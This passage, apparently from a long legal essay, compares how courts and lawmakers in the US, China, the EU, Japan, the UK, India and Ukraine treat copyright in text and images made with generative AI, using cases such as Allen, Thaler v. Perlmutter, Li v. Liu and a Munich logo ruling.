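Law360 reports that in April 2025 Allen hired the lawyer who was representing a computer scientist in a challenge to the Office's rule that only human authors qualify. The computer scientist is Stephen Thaler, who claimed that a machine had created a picture by itself. Allen's argument is different, because it depends on his being the author and Midjourney being a tool. His complaint says that the courts were right to deny copyright in Thaler's case.

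### Edward Lee's argument

In September 2025 the law professor Edward Lee filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Allen. Lee told the judge that no federal court had yet reviewed the Office's authorship test for a work made with prompts. *Prompting Progress* (Lee, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument and attacks the guidance the Office issued that year.

Lee reads the guidance as requiring authors to have sufficient control, avoid random elements, predict the finished work and dictate its specific results. Lee finds none of these requirements in the Constitution, Supreme Court decisions or any version of the Copyright Act. Lee instead proposes a "bare minimum" test, under which a person who makes something with AI is its author if they contributed the extremely low level of creativity that *Feist* requires. Many prompted works would pass, but not all, and a work that a system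 generated entirely by itself would fail. Congress could still change the rule if it turned out badly.

Part of this criticism no longer applies, because the U.S. Copyright Office said in its 2026 brief that randomness does not prevent registration and that Allen's case did not depend on whether an author must intend every result. The Office still requires control, the item on Lee's list that matters most to someone who writes with prompts.

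The bare minimum test also doesn't settle which parts of the output a person originated. *Feist* sets how much creativity a person needs, but it also limits the copyright to what that person originated. Even if a long prompt easily meets the standard, the court must still decide which parts of the model's 600 words came from the person who wrote the prompt.

Lee (2026), in *Vibe Coding Authorship*, gives a more complete answer, this time for text. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and having an AI system write the code. Lee argues that people who do this can be authors through their original selection and arrangement of elements, such as how they structure a program's modules or what the program displays on screen. But the copyright would be thin, protecting only against near-identical copies. If that proved inadequate, Congress could create a separate, limited right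 for such programs. Lee also hopes the rule would give companies a reason to keep employing people instead of leaving all their programming to AI agents, since only the human contribution would be protected.

This claim is more modest than Allen's and easier to defend. Under it, a person can be an author without having chosen every line, and courts do less damage if they are too generous about who qualifies. But it also gives up a lot of protection, because a competitor could study a vibe-coded program, have a model write a somewhat different version and owe nothing.

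Fenwick and Jurcys (2023) reach a similar view, starting from a concert at which the DJ David Guetta played lyrics and a voice in the style of Eminem, both made with AI tools. They describe this creativity as a loop in which a person conceives something, prompts, generates, refines and uses the result, and they think the existing American idea of originality can accommodate it. A legal commentary on Mondaq criticizes the Office for treating "AI-generated" as if it meant "AI-authored", when most users still direct and curate the output. That fairly describes how people work, but it doesn't show that directing is authorship, which Allen has to prove.

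### Dreamwriter and Li v. Liu

The Chinese internet company Tencent developed a program called Dreamwriter to write news reports. In August 2018, Dreamwriter produced a short midday report on the Shanghai stock market, which Tencent published with a note that its robot had written the article automatically. Another company copied the article onto its website, and Tencent sued. In 2019, the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen ruled for Tencent and awarded it 1,500 yuan, a little over 200 dollars.

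Nobody at Tencent wrote the article's sentences, which the program produced in about two minutes. The court based its decision on what Tencent's team had done beforehand. The team had chosen the input data, set the conditions that would trigger an article, selected the template and the stock of language it drew on, and trained the part of the system that checked drafts. The court counted these choices as intellectual activity directly connected to the article's expression. It treated Tencent itself as the author, because Chinese law allows this when a company organizes a work and takes responsibility for it.

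*Dreamwriter* is the closest decided case on text, but it gives the prompter only limited support. A person chose the templates, and a template such as "the index rose by X per cent to Y points" already contains much of the finished sentence. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story chooses no templates or training data. If the decisive choices are those made in setting up the system, the company that built the chatbot looks like a better candidate for authorship than its user.

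In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled directly on a user's claim. Li made a portrait of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion and posted it online. Liu, a blogger, used it to illustrate a poem, without permission and without Li's watermark. The court ordered Liu to apologize and pay 500 yuan.

The court found intellectual input at several points. Li decided how the woman should look, chose and ordered the prompts, and set the program's technical parameters. After seeing a first result, Li added prompts and changed parameters until the picture was right, which the court took as evidence of personal aesthetic judgement. The court also ruled out the developers of Stable Diffusion as authors, because they had made a tool and had no particular picture in mind.

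Allen did most of these things too, and far more often, so he would have had a good chance in Beijing, at least if he had been willing to show his prompts. Chinese courts have since rejected claims from people who could not document how they made a picture. Lee lists China, the EU and South Korea among the places whose general approach matches the bare minimum test. *Li v. Liu* partly supports that, but it and *Dreamwriter* are trial court decisions that do not bind other Chinese judges, and the sums involved were tiny.

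### The detailed prompter and the detailed client

The commission cases remain the main obstacle to this view in the United States. Its defenders need to explain why giving notes to a language model should make someone an author when giving the same notes to a ghostwriter would not.

The Beijing court distinguished using an AI model from commissioning a painter, who has a will of their own and puts their own choices and judgement into the picture. It reasoned that an AI model has no free will and is not a legal person, so someone who uses one is using a tool, and a court does not have to decide between two people.

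This argument raises a point that courts never had to address in the commission cases, but it explains only why nobody else is the author, not why the prompter is. The designer of the wildflower garden had no human rival for authorship either, and still lost. The prompter's notes are also no more detailed when they go to a model than when they go to a ghostwriter. If "make the second paragraph colder" leaves a ghostwriter free to choose among hundreds of possible sentences, it leaves the model equally free.

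If a client loses because the ghostwriter has a better claim, then a prompter, who has no ghostwriter to compete with, should do better, and the Beijing court is right. But if the client loses because notes are only ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, the prompter loses for the same reason. The American decisions mostly give the second reason. In *M.G.B. Homes*, the court said that the ideas the builder passed on to the person who drew the plans "were not copyrightable", and that would have been just as true if a machine had drawn them.

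Unlike a ghostwriter, a model can also produce a new draft in seconds and be corrected any number of times, so a prompter can intervene far more often than a client could. This supports a claim to authorship only if the interventions are specific enough. A client who spent a year saying only "colder" would not become an author of the book. A client who supplied a replacement for every weak sentence would become the author of much of it, as would someone who did the same with a model's draft.

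### The prompted stories again

Version 1 of the ferry story, made from a one-line prompt, is hard for this view to exclude. Allen would probably not claim copyright in it, since he stresses that he did more than click a button and accepts that a picture should have no copyright if the system wrote its own prompts. The Beijing court would find almost none of the acts it listed in *Li v. Liu*, because the user set no parameters, made no adjustments and did barely any design. Yet a ferry pilot's last crossing is a small creative idea, and if slight creativity in the prompt is enough, it is not obvious why this one fails. Lee says only that some prompted works would not pass. The bare minimum test can exclude version 1 only if ideas don't count, and the Office uses that same rule to exclude version 2.

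This view is meant to protect work like Version 2, with its long prompt and forty rounds of corrections. Under Allen's argument, the writer would be the author of the entire story, including sentences that the model chose and the writer left alone. Under Lee's more recent proposal, the writer would own a thin copyright in the selection and arrangement. That copyright would stop a website from reposting the story almost word for word, but not a rival from retelling it in new sentences.

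The Office's test nearly reverses that, giving the writer no claim to the wording and perhaps a narrow claim to the plot. Lee's rule would therefore better protect a writer who is mainly worried about someone copying the whole story, because it covers such copying without requiring anyone to prove where the plot came from.

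## The view that the person's choices must show in the result: Europe and Japan

In the European Union, copyright covers a text if it is "the author's own intellectual creation". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for the national courts, takes this to mean that the text reflects its author's personality through free and creative choices. A European judge therefore looks for the person's choices in the finished text, while the US Copyright Office asks how far the person controlled the text's expressive elements. The two approaches give the same result for most prompted texts, but not all. Japan takes a similar approach to Europe's but considers more openly how the person worked.

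### Free and creative choices

EU legislation has no general definition of a work. Hugenholtz and Quintais, in *Copyright and Artificial Creation*, explain that the directives applied the phrase "own intellectual creation" only to a few categories, such as computer programs and databases, until the Court extended it to all works in *Infopaq* (2009). In that case, a company had scanned newspaper articles and kept eleven-word extracts. The Court said that a writer can create something original through the "choice, sequence and combination" of words, though not through a single word on its own. Even an eleven-word extract might therefore qualify.

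This favors people who write their own sentences over people who prompt, because those who prompt leave the choice and combination of words to the model. But the Court also mentioned the form of an article and the manner in which it presents its subject, and a person can decide both without writing any of its sentences.

*Painer* (2011) helps the prompter more. It concerned ordinary school portraits, and the Court found that a photographer can make creative choices before the shot (pose and lighting), during it (framing and angle) and after it (developing technique). In *Cofemel* (2019), a dispute over clothing designs, the Court added that reflecting the author's personality through such choices is both necessary and sufficient for originality. An attractive appearance is not enough, and a design dictated entirely by technical constraints cannot be a work. The Court had already held in *Football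 Dataco*, its nearest equivalent to *Feist*, that hard work does not count towards originality either.

The required level of creativity is low. In September 2026 the Court held that a teacher's Facebook post telling parents she did not want gifts could be a work. Managing IP's *Social media posts can be copyright-protected works* (2026), written by lawyers on the teacher's side, reports that the Court considered the text's length irrelevant. So a 600-word story about a ferry pilot is not too short to qualify, but the difficulty is finding a person's choices in it.

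### Four steps for a text made with AI

Hugenholtz and Quintais turn the Court's decisions into a four-step test. The output must belong to the literary, scientific or artistic domain, it must involve human intellectual effort, it must reflect creative choices, and the person must have expressed those choices in the output. A story generated from a prompt easily passes the first two steps.

For the third, Hugenholtz and Quintais divide creative work into conception, execution and redaction. Conception means planning the work in some detail, including its genre, style and plot. Execution turns the plan into a draft, and redaction prepares the draft for publication. A model does most of the execution, but a person usually still does the conception and redaction, and choices at both of those stages counted in *Painer*. They conclude that an output will probably qualify if it reflects a person's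 creative choices at any stage.

On the fourth step, they think a general conception of the work is enough. The person need not have foreseen every detail, as long as the result stays within that conception. Even a completely unexpected output might become a work through later editing.

Hugenholtz and Quintais made an exception for text generators because they could find hardly any creative choice beyond the prompt. In 2021, programs such as Talk to Transformer simply continued whatever the user had typed. That part of their article is now more dated than the rest. A writer who gives a chatbot a plan for each scene and then corrects the draft forty times comes much closer to what they call conception and redaction.

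A later ruling also affects their conclusion. They thought that the creative process mattered more to the Court than the result, and that the author's creativity need not be objectively visible in the output. In December 2025 the Court decided *Mio and konektra*, two disputes over alleged copies of dining tables and modular shelving. The CJEU's *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that an author's intentions can count only if the author expressed them in the work. A judge may consider the creative process but cannot treat it as decisive. According to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), a judge also cannot presume that a free choice was creative, and must identify the creative choices in the object itself.

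This limits how useful a chat log is to a writer. The log can show that the writer asked for a bitter narrator, but the bitterness also has to appear in the text, and the text can't show whose idea it was. *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post on the ruling, accepts the focus on the result for furniture. But it argues that people who used AI should have to reveal more about how they worked, because an AI system can produce something that looks original with very little human involvement.

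### An editor of someone else's words

A Romanian case that reached the Court in the same period is closer to prompted writing, because the person claiming authorship had worked on words that were mostly not his own. Professor Dan Slușanschi had reconstructed a Latin history by the eighteenth-century prince Dimitrie Cantemir, correcting the manuscript and adding notes. A later publisher reproduced his edition in full and mentioned him only in footnotes. The defendants argued that an editor trying to restore another man's text has no room to express himself.

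In March 2026 the Court held that such an edition can be a work, and left the Romanian judges to decide whether this one was. The copyright blog The IPKat reports that the Court thought Slușanschi's grammatical and lexical choices might be merely technical, while the edition's structure and its arrangement of text and notes might reflect his personality. His copyright would cover only what he contributed, and Cantemir's text would remain free for anyone to use. The IPKat's post expresses doubt that reconstructing someone else's text can be original at all.

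Diaconiță (2026), in *Originality in Thin Spaces*, applies the ruling to generative AI. He argues that a person's originality can lie in selecting, refining and structuring what a model produces, even if no single sentence would qualify. He acknowledges that Slușanschi made the textual choices himself, whereas a prompter works on an algorithm's output, but he thinks this difference doesn't matter as long as the person had room to choose and used it.

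It probably matters more than that. The comparison works well for a text's structure but much less well for its wording, because Slușanschi chose the new word himself when he replaced a corrupt one, whereas the new word comes from the model when a writer asks it for a better one.

### Prague: a prompt of two sentences

In October 2023, the Municipal Court in Prague gave what was probably Europe's first ruling on copyright in AI output. The claimant had asked the image generator DALL-E for a picture of two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a law office in Prague, with only their hands showing. A law firm put the picture on its website, and the claimant sued to have it taken down. The court dismissed the claim because no natural person had created the picture. Fučík (2024) notes in *Artificial intelligence cannot create an author's work, the court stated* that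 nobody appealed.

Lawyers disagree about how much the court decided. Bird & Bird's *Czech Court denies copyright Protection of AI-Generated Work in First Ever Ruling* reads the judgment as excluding AI output from copyright in principle. A commentary on Mondaq suggests that the claimant might have won with more specific instructions about colours or surroundings and better proof of having given them. Tse (2024), in *Graphic images created by artificial intelligence does not constitute copyrighted works*, treats the court's remarks on the picture as obiter dictum, an opinion not needed to decide the case. The Mondaq commentary fits better with the CJEU's case law, since *Painer* leaves little basis for refusing protection to a work just because a machine helped to make it.

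According to the Czech law firm Peterka Partners, someone who uploads their own photograph and asks for more contrast is using a tool on an existing work, while someone who starts from a text prompt has, under the Prague decision, contributed only a theme or an idea. This distinction resembles the US Copyright Office's treatment of expressive inputs.

### Munich: 1,700 characters and a more feminine hand

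More detailed instructions would not necessarily have helped the Prague claimant. In February 2026 a court in Munich considered much longer instructions and still found no author. The plaintiff had made three logos with a generative AI system, and an acquaintance used them on his own website after the plaintiff warned that he would sue. The court suspected that both men were partly interested in the legal question, but accepted that their dispute was real.

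The plaintiff compared himself to a sculptor who keeps checking the stone against the figure in his mind, much as Jason Allen compares his prompts to a search for an imagined picture. In *On the copyright protection of products created using generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the Munich District Court accepts that a person can become an author through prompting, including a series of prompts. But the creative elements in the prompts must "dominate the output", so that the whole counts as that person's own creation. The plaintiff had to prove that they did, and he did not do so for any of the logos.

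- For a laptop with a floating law book, he had written two lines asking for something "simple but unusual". The court found no creative decision in them.
- For an envelope in front of a columned building, he wrote and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters. Much of it asked for qualities such as "modern" and "minimal", or offered the system a choice, for example between waves, rays and concentric circles. It specified navy blue and then invited the system to add other colours if they seemed a good fit. The court thought the prompt no different from a written order to a human designer.
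- For a handshake with a ringing bell, he picked one of four suggestions and then refined it. He assigned skin colours to the two hands, asked for one of them to be more feminine and told the system to make the bell "look more artistic". The court regarded some of these steps as routine corrections and others as open-ended requests that left the design to the system.

The handshake is the most debatable of the three. The plaintiff chose to give the hands different skin colours to represent diversity, and that choice is visible in the logo. The court treated it as a minor influence on a design that the AI had already formed. This follows if human choices must dominate, but that requirement is hard to find in the CJEU's decisions. A portrait photograph, for example, can be protected even if the sitter's face shapes the result more than the photographer's choices do. On a more literal reading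 of *Infopaq*, the plaintiff might have had a narrow copyright in whatever he had creatively decided, although a single skin colour would hardly be enough.

Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author*, a commentary that supports the decision, gives Gerhard Richter's window in Cologne Cathedral as an example of what might have been enough. A computer program arranged the window's 11,263 squares of glass partly at random. Richter chose the 72 colours, set the rules for mirroring the patterns, and changed the arrangement by hand where the squares happened to form numbers or faces. A Cologne appeals court treated the window as a protected work in 2025, but nobody in that case disputed that it was one. The example is therefore better evidence of what lawyers assume than of what a judge would decide if the question were argued. Richter also differs from someone who only prompts because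 he placed some of the squares himself.

### Italy and the other member states

Italy added the requirement of human work to its copyright statute in September 2025. Law No. 132 of 2025 extends protection to works created with the help of AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work. The EU test already implied this requirement, and the law leaves judges to decide how much work is enough.

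In November 2026, the creators of Italian Brainrot, a cast of AI-generated cartoon creatures, failed to stop a line of trading cards. According to *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright*, in the newsletter The Tokyo Ticker (2026), a judge in Genoa found that their ChatGPT session of six prompts in 15 minutes did not prove that they were the authors.

Most EU governments think existing copyright principles are adequate for AI-generated material, according to FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026). The paper, by an association that promotes free software, reports their answers to a 2024 questionnaire on AI and copyright from the Council of the EU, where the governments meet. They would deny copyright to wholly generated material and allow it for partly generated material if the human input was significant. These answers don't bind the CJEU, and "significant" is broad enough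 to allow both the Munich court's approach and a more generous one. Ireland's statute, like the UK's, has a separate provision for computer-generated works with no human author.

### Japan

Japanese law protects creative expressions of thoughts or feelings. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, issued guidance in 2024 on when a person who uses AI has contributed enough for copyright protection. The agency considers the content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs and any later edits.

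The Agency gives these factors different weight. Detailed instructions support a claim to authorship if they specify creative expression, but a long prompt that conveys only ideas does not. The number of attempts does not count by itself, although it can support a claim if the person studied each result and revised the instructions accordingly. Picking one output from several is not enough on its own. Someone who edits the output can own the creative changes, but editing does not give them ownership of the rest.

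In November 2025, police in Chiba, near Tokyo, referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors for allegedly reproducing an image that another man had made with Stable Diffusion. A press report that Currier reposts says the suspect had put it on the cover of a book he was selling. The image's maker said he had given detailed instructions and entered more than 20,000 prompts, and the police concluded that he owned the copyright, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). Automaton's *Japan's legal experts think AI-generated images can qualify as copyrighted works* describes it as the first such case in the country.

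The maker used about thirty times as many prompts as Allen did. Under the Agency's guidance, the content of the prompts matters far more than their number, but the press reported little about that content. The reports also end at the referral, in which the police only asked prosecutors to consider charges. The police were willing to treat a prompter as an author, as the Beijing court did in *Li v. Liu*, but the case establishes nothing about Japanese law.

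### Compared with the American test

European courts reach the same result as the US Copyright Office when the prompt is short or general, and neither counts effort toward copyright protection. The Munich court and the Office both compare the person writing the prompt to a designer's client.

The Munich court differs most clearly from the Office in allowing for authorship through prompts alone, which the Office rules out for now. In Europe, a person can also rely on planning choices that show in the result, whereas the Office mostly treats planning as ideas.

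The comparison with a commissioned artist is also weaker in some European countries. Under the Dutch Copyright Act, a person is the author of a work if someone else makes it to that person's design and under their direction and supervision. Hugenholtz and Quintais regard this as typical of many national laws. A client who directs a Dutch ghostwriter closely enough might therefore have a claim to authorship. But the instructions have to be specific. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court held that technical specifications for a program do not count as protected design material if the programmer still has to take creative steps. This weakens the claim of someone who describes an app to a coding model and leaves it to design the rest.

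European law also has no equivalent of the "thin" copyright in *Feist*. Once a text qualifies as a work, it receives the same protection even if the author had little creative freedom. Wolters Kluwer's *Reconstructing the Author, Not Re-Privatising the Text* warns against overstating this point, because copyright still covers only what the author contributed.

### The prompted story in Europe

In version 2 of the ferry story, the writer's long prompt set the characters and the order of the scenes. Both remain in the finished text, so those choices show in the result. The forty corrections are more mixed. Cutting the dog was a definite decision about content, but asking for a colder second paragraph is much like asking for a more artistic bell.

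Under Hugenholtz and Quintais's test, the writer is probably an author. A judge who followed the Munich court would be harder to persuade, because the model's sentences might seem to dominate the writer's plan. The writer's best chance would be to show that the prompt settled what happens in each scene and how the narrator tells it, and left little but the phrasing to the model.

Even if the writer succeeded, they would not own the wording of version 2. Copying a striking eleven-word sentence might infringe under *Infopaq* if the writer had written it by hand, but not if the model chose it. A website that reposted the whole story would copy the writer's characters and structure as well as the model's prose, so the writer could object. The writer might also be able to stop a rival from retelling the story in new sentences, if the plot was detailed enough to be more than an idea and a court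 could recognize it in the retelling.

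## Protection without a human author, or no protection at all

Version 1 of the ferry story, made from a one-line prompt, fails most of the tests described so far. If such a text has no human author, lawmakers can either give somebody a right in it anyway, as Britain and Ukraine do, or let anyone copy it.

Supporters of protecting text without a human author point out that it may be useful. A weather bulletin is worth as much to a sailor when a program writes it, and somebody may have paid to set up the program and check its output. If competitors can copy the bulletin at once, fewer people may be willing to pay for it. The human authorship requirement also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, because the same text appears to have copyright if a person claims to have written it. Stephen Thaler, by contrast, has spent years trying to get copyright for a picture that he openly says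 a machine made.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Thaler built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. His US copyright application listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. He described the picture as "created autonomously by machine" (quoted in Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid*). The US Copyright Office refused to register it because the application named no human author. A federal court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court did the same on 18 March 2025.

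The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. Copyright belongs to the author from the start, and a machine can't own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and a machine has no life to measure. The Act also lets an author's widow, widower or children inherit certain rights, requires a signature for transfers, and requires joint authors to intend to merge their contributions. Where it mentions machines, it treats them as equipment that people use. The court concluded that the Act's text as a whole "is best read as making humanity a necessary condition for authorship", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

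Companies can be authors under the Act even though they don't die or marry, because it treats an employer as the author of what its employees write. Thaler argued that his picture was also a work made for hire, with the machine in the employee's place. Reed Smith's *DC Circuit Affirms AI Cannot Be Author Under Copyright Act* explains that this argument failed because a human being must create the work before the law can treat the employer as its author. Congress also set a separate copyright term for works made for hire, which runs from publication or creation instead of from the author's death. That term accommodates employers without a lifespan, but Congress made no such provision for machines.

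Thaler made a better textual argument in his petition to the Supreme Court. Crouch (2026), in *“Anonymous Work” and the AI Author Fight*, explains that the Act defines an anonymous work as one whose copies identify no natural person as author. Thaler asked why Congress would need that category if every author had to be a natural person. The wording is odd, but it concerns what appears on the copies, so a novel with no name on its title page is anonymous even though a person wrote it.

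In court Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had created the machine that made the picture. This was the more important argument for most people who use AI. The judges held that he had waived it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). He had told the Copyright Office that no person contributed anything creative, and courts reviewing an agency's decision don't usually let an applicant contradict what he told the agency.

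### What the refusal of review leaves open

In October 2025, Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government opposed his petition. Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, notes that the government relied entirely on the wording of the statute, avoiding arguments about incentives and leaving open the harder questions about people who work with AI. The justices considered the petition at their conference on 27 February 2026 and denied it on 2 March, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog.

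Because a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on it, other appeals courts may disagree with the D.C. Circuit's decision, though it still binds the federal trial court in Washington. The refusal also leaves open how much a person must contribute, which is the dispute in Jason Allen's case. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) points out that the D.C. Circuit did not decide whether Thaler could have been the author, or what limits the Constitution places on authorship.

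In *Feist*, the Supreme Court described originality as a constitutional requirement for copyright. If only a person can be original, Congress might have to protect machine-made work with something other than copyright, under a different power such as its power to regulate commerce.

### Britain's rule of 1988

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". Section 9(3) treats the person who makes the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author. Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years from creation, compared with the author's life plus 70 years for an ordinary book.

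The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Parliament's aims. The minister, Lord Young of Graffham, called the bill the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with artificial intelligence, and wanted people to be able to invest in the technology "with confidence". The government was thinking of material such as weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Such material was expensive to produce in the 1980s, and it was unclear whether copyright covered it.

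With a modern chatbot, it is less clear who made the necessary arrangements. The government thinks it will usually be the person who typed the prompt. But the company that trained the model did far more of the arranging, and the nearest English decision favours the company. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), about an arcade game based on pool, the High Court held that the game's designer, and not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. The comparison is imperfect because the player could only bring up images that the designer had prepared for, while a chatbot user can ask for text on a subject the developers never thought about, such as a ferry pilot's last crossing.

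The larger problem is that section 9(3) applies only to original literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works. British courts now use the European test of originality, so a computer-generated work must both show an author's personal choices and have no human author. The UK government thinks a court is unlikely to conclude that the section can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. But the government can't say what an original text with no human author would look like, and no court has had to decide.

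### India: originality in the work, authorship in a person

In another of Thaler's cases, India's copyright registrar has offered a way to avoid the contradiction. Since 1994, Indian law has treated "the person who causes the work to be created" as the author of a computer-generated work. In May 2022, Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* in India, this time listing the author as DABUS, the AI system he also names as inventor in his patent applications. The application was still undecided in 2026, when he asked the Delhi High Court to order a decision (*Dr. Stephen L. Thaler v. Union of India*).

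In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), issued on 31 August, the registrar, Unnat Pandit, treated the picture's originality and its authorship as separate questions. He found the picture original because it had at least a minimal degree of creativity, its composition was not the inevitable result of a mechanical process, and nobody had shown that it was copied. It could be original even though no person had chosen the final colours and shapes.

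The registrar then asked who had caused the picture to exist. Thaler had built and configured the system and trained it on photographs he had taken. He had also chosen thesaurus entries and English sentences for it, written short descriptions linking the words to the pictures, and started the process. DABUS then produced the picture without a text prompt. The registrar concluded that Thaler had caused the picture to exist, and that DABUS could not be its author because it isn't a legal person. It can't, for instance, own a copyright or transfer one to Thaler.

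Thaler objected that naming him would give him credit for a picture he might not have had the skill to make. At a hearing in June, the registrar offered to let him put his own name on the form. He would agree only if the register also recorded DABUS as the generator, so the registrar rejected the application. Thaler can still reapply in his own name, and he would probably succeed on the registrar's reasoning, even though he lost in the United States with the same picture.

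The order makes the Indian provision workable, but does so by accepting creativity that belongs to no particular person. The US Copyright Office refused to accept such creativity in Allen's case.

The order is also less helpful to users of commercial chatbots than it first appears. Thaler built, trained and ran his system, whereas a company built and trained the one that produced the ferry story, and the writer only typed a prompt. The registrar said that designing or owning a system does not make someone the author of everything it produces, which counts against the company. But he also looked for a person who "exercised such creative control" that the work could fairly be attributed to them, and a one-line prompt gives the writer very little control. An Indian court could reasonably hold that neither the company nor the writer caused the story to be created in the required sense. The registrar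 limited his ruling to the facts of this application, and it doesn't bind the courts.

### Ukraine: a right without originality

Ukraine avoids the contradiction by not requiring originality. Its copyright law, in force since January 2023, creates a separate right for "non-original objects" generated by a computer program. The object must differ from existing similar objects and be generated without a person's direct participation. The right belongs to whoever owns the rights in the program or uses the program lawfully. It lasts 25 years and doesn't include an author's personal rights, such as the right to be named.

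This is more coherent than section 9(3), because nobody has to pretend that the machine's owner is an author. It is closer to a record company's right in a sound recording, which rewards the company for making the recording whether or not anyone was creative. But the law still needs a rule for choosing between the developer and the user when both claim the same text. It also isn't obvious whether writing a prompt is direct participation. If a long prompt counts as direct participation but isn't enough for ordinary copyright, its writer could get neither right, while someone who typed one line gets 25 years of protection.

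### Britain's plan to give the right up

Britain is moving away from this kind of protection. In a consultation that ended in February 2025, the UK government said it would prefer to remove the right unless people could show it did some good. Of the online respondents who answered the questions on computer-generated works, 78 per cent opposed keeping the right. Most of the consultation's responses came from the creative industries, and many followed template letters, so that figure isn't a good measure of public opinion. But AI companies did little to defend the right. OpenAI said removal would not affect the company, because it doesn't claim copyright in what its models produce.

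About a third of respondents answered a question about how removing the right would affect their own organization, and 41 per cent of those expected harm, often because they thought removal would cause confusion. Some respondents suggested keeping a weaker right modelled on the one for sound recordings, with a term of between two and ten years. But the government found minimal evidence that anyone was using the existing right. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025) also argues for repeal, based on how the section was lobbied for and drafted.

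In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the right "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value", while continuing to monitor its use. It gave no date. On 13 October, the chair of the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee complained in a letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), that the government had still not said what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright. The letter doesn't mention computer-generated works. Section 9(3) therefore has not been repealed, and a British user who types a one-line prompt can still argue for 50 years of protection.

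Repeal would affect text more than music or film. A machine-made song would lose protection for its tune and lyrics, but the recording would keep its own copyright, and so would a machine-made film. The nearest equivalent for text is the right in the typographical arrangement of a published edition, which protects the page layout but not the words.

### The case for leaving the text free

Copyright needs a justification because it stops people from copying and adapting a text or makes them pay to do so. The usual one is that a novel can take years to write and seconds to copy, so without protection too few people would write novels. A model produces text without this incentive. A person still has to run it, but at ten dollars per million tokens, for example, the roughly 800 tokens of the ferry story cost less than one cent. The UK government doubts that there is any market failure to correct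 when another work costs so little to produce.

The low cost of generating text also makes the right easier to abuse. At that price, someone could generate a million stories for about 8,000 dollars, then accuse novelists of copying whichever ones resembled their books. A novelist who had never seen the generated story could plead independent creation, but might have to pay a lawyer to prove it.

The US Copyright Office considered the incentive argument in its 2025 report and concluded that nobody had made the case for a new right. It noted that AI developers already have patents, trade secrets, copyright in their own software and the advantage of being first to market. It also worried that easily generated material could crowd out human work and make good writing harder to find.

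That last worry is a good reason not to reward people for producing more AI-generated text, but it doesn't show that leaving the text unprotected would help human writers. Publishers can sell a text that has no copyright, so removing copyright wouldn't spare people from competing with AI output, as some British respondents thought it would. A website owner who wants cheap articles may even prefer text they can copy for free to text they must license from a writer. Denying copyright makes AI-generated text less profitable only where copyright would have stopped a competitor from copying it.

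### What is known about incentives

Some research supports the view that copyright encourages people to create. The economists Michela Giorcelli and Petra Moser, in *Copyrights and Creativity* (2020), compared Italian states that adopted copyright early, under Napoleon's influence, with states that did not. Composers in the early states produced more operas, including more that stayed popular. But an opera takes months of a trained composer's time, so this is little evidence that copyright would encourage the creation of a text that costs less than a cent to generate.

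European databases are a closer comparison, because the EU gave them a right based on investment instead of originality. Under a 1996 directive that member states had to implement by the start of 1998, anyone who invests substantially in a database can stop others from extracting large parts of it, even if it is as unoriginal as Rural's white pages in *Feist*. The United States has no such right. When the European Commission evaluated the policy in 2005, it found 3,095 European entries in a leading database directory for 2004, compared with 3,092 in 1998, and called the right's effect on production unproven. The count had risen and fallen in between, and the dot-com collapse may have hidden some benefit. Still, anyone proposing a similar right for AI-generated text should explain why it would work better.

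The argument for protecting machine-written text is strongest when something other than the writing makes it expensive, as with a technical manual that engineers spend weeks checking. Copyright may protect their corrections, but it would not protect a sentence they only confirmed was accurate. A short-term right limited to text that required substantial investment could fill that gap. Such a right would have to exclude the ferry story, but neither section 9(3) nor the Ukrainian law requires substantial investment.

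The UK government notes that the United States and China both attract more AI investment than Britain, although neither has a special right for computer-generated works. These figures don't support the warning some commenters gave the US Copyright Office that America would fall behind countries that protect AI output. Copyright also applies country by country, so American and British companies gain nothing by moving their writers between the two countries. An American company that publishes AI-generated text in Britain can generally rely on British law there, and a British company gets no extra protection in the United States.

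Others were concerned about creators with disabilities, who may depend on AI to make work they could not otherwise produce. The Office answered that existing law protects their work when AI helps convey their own expression. It cited the country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke. His producers used AI to recreate his voice on a new song, and the Office registered the recording.

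That answer works well for a writer who dictates or picks out letters with eye movements, because the writer has chosen the words. It doesn't help someone who can manage only short prompts and leaves the wording to the model. A right in machine-written text would help that person, but it would also go to everyone else who typed a one-line prompt, so a rule about how much direction counts as authorship would help more precisely.

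## Patents: how much of an AI-assisted invention a person must have conceived

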